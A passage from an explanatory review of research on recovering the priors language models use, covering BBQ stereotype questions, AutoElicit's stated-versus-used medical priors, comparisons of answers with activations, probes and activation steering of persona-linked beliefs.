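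Cheng and colleagues then applied the method to BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. They used questions whose context doesn't contain enough information to answer them. Each question had a stereotyped answer, an answer that went against the stereotype, and "unknown", which was correct. They estimated a separate prior for each of six topics, including age, disability and religion.

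The standard BBQ score combines how often a model avoids "unknown" with which way its other answers lean. The recovered priors show the two separately. The larger Gemma had similar positive scores, which indicate stereotyping, for disability and religion. For disability, it gave little probability to "unknown" and a substantial share to each of the other answers. For religion, it gave most of the probability to "unknown", and the rest leaned towards the stereotype. The smaller Gemma often split its probability fairly evenly between the stereotyped and opposite answers, so its score could be near zero even if it made many unsupported guesses.

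This is a more informative description of bias than a single score. Calling it a prior is less convincing, because Cheng and colleagues treat these prompts as containing no evidence for any answer. A careful reader would choose "unknown" because the context leaves out the necessary facts, so the prompts do contain evidence for that answer. If every prompt supports "unknown" by the same amount, the method adds that support to u and can't separate it from a constant preference. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet tested models on prompts with varying evidence, where the method would have its main advantage over averaging.

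The uncertainty estimates don't resolve this problem. They were fairly narrow for most of the priors, but an average over enough prompts is precise even if the individual answers vary a lot.

Cheng and colleagues describe the prior they recovered as a surrogate that summarises the model's behaviour, "not meant to represent an explicit internal object stored by the LLM". They also don't assume that language models use Bayesian inference to produce their answers. The same caution applies to a chain, which starts from less detailed information about the same answers.

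### The prior a model states and the one it uses

A researcher could also ask a model for its prior directly. Sun and Zhang tried a version of this by asking GPT-4o to state its probability of choosing each brand of nappies. The demand curve based on these stated probabilities differed markedly from the one based on the model's actual choices.

Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025), in *AutoElicit*, made a more detailed comparison using medical predictions. They asked models for a mean and standard deviation describing how strongly each feature of a patient should affect a prediction. They repeated the question with 100 different descriptions of the task, then combined the resulting 100 Gaussian distributions for each feature into a stated prior.

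To find the prior GPT-3.5-turbo used when making predictions, they told it to behave like a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. They gave it 25 made-up patients at a time, with no examples of correct answers, and calculated the weights that best fitted its predictions. They did this five times for each of the 100 descriptions. The spread of these weights was their estimate of the prior.

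Capstick and colleagues found that the two priors differed on all five medical datasets. The energy statistic, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1, was lowest for thyroid disease (0.15) and highest for urinary infections (0.39). They suggest that the stated prior may not reliably reflect the model's knowledge, or that the model may be unable to use that knowledge when predicting. They favour the second explanation because the weights in the model's predictions were often close to zero, as if the features hardly mattered.

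The stated priors were often useful. In a study of people with dementia, an ordinary statistical model that used them could accurately predict urinary infections more than six months earlier in the data collection than one with an uninformative prior. This shows that the stated priors contained medical information, but not that GPT-3.5-turbo itself used them.

The model didn't update its working prior reliably either. After seeing examples, its predictions for diabetes roughly matched what Bayes' rule would give, but those for heart disease didn't. For breast cancer and thyroid disease, its predictions weren't linear enough to test. GPT-3.5-turbo is an old model, and calculating weighted sums without writing out the steps may have been too hard for it. A newer model might use its stated prior more consistently, but researchers would have to test this.

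### Comparing answers with activations

Researchers can test mechanisms using activations, which they can both read and change. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison between a model's answers and its internals. It tests eight open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 5,000 common nouns.

In the forced-choice task, a model was given a noun and picked the two most closely related words from a list of 16. In the free-association task, it wrote five words it associated with a noun. The researchers used more than 17 million trials to work out which nouns each model treated as similar in each task. They then compared these results with the similarity of the model's activations for the same nouns.

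| Compared with the model's own activations | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Activations of the other seven models | 0.74 |
| The model's forced choices | 0.43 |
| FastText, an older set of word vectors | 0.20 |
| The model's free associations | 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 |

Forced choices therefore contain information about a model's internals, and much more than free associations do. This is encouraging for chains built on choices, although they usually offer two options instead of 16. But the activations of other models predicted a model's internals far better than its own answers did. Adding both kinds of answer to a prediction based on the other models and the word vectors raised the variance explained only from 56.9% to 58.7%. Schiekiera and colleagues also note that a correlation doesn't show that the activations cause the answers.

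In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) gave Llama-2-7B a series of numbers to continue. They trained *probes*, small networks that read the model's activations before it wrote a digit, to predict the distribution of 100 sampled answers. The probes closely predicted the mean and median, and also tracked the spread. A similar probe might use a single pass to predict the distribution of a model's answers to a Gibbs question, including any bias towards round numbers.

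Probes can also find preferences. *Utility Engineering* (2025) used a model's activations to predict utilities fitted to its forced choices. In a chain, log p(x | c) plays much the same role as these utilities. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) also tested, in Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, whether shifting the activations along a probe's direction changes which task the model chooses. This intervention gives stronger evidence than prediction alone, because a probe can find information that the model never uses.

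Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, used interventions to study something that behaves like a prior. They asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it agreed with statements typical of a persona, such as a narcissist. They varied the number of example answers in the prompt, N, and the distance m by which they moved the activations towards the persona. Their formula for the log-odds of an answer that fits the persona is

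am + b + kN^(1−α),

where a, b, k and α are constants fitted to the data. Like Cheng and colleagues' model, it adds evidence to a starting preference. Suppose b = −4, k = 1 and α = 0.5. Without intervention, the model needs 16 examples before both answers are equally likely. Moving the activations enough to add 2 to the log-odds reduces this to 4.

The formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities at held-out values of m. "Yes" was the answer that fitted the persona for only half of the statements, so a general tendency to agree can't explain the result. But shifting the prior has the same effect on the log-odds as adding a constant amount of evidence, so the formula alone can't show that the intervention changed a stored prior. Bigelow and colleagues also found that the intervention usually worked in only one or a few layers and had no clear effect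 in some models.

Nobody appears to have made such a comparison for the chains. It should be possible, since Choi and colleagues ran theirs on open models whose activations researchers can read and change. A researcher could recover a model's strawberry colours with a chain, look for a direction in the model's activations that predicts the choices, and repeat the chain after moving the activations along that direction. If the recovered colours and the hues the model wrote when asked directly both changed as predicted, that would be good evidence of a shared internal representation. If only the chain's choices changed, the direction would probably have more to do with choosing between two options than with the colour of strawberries.
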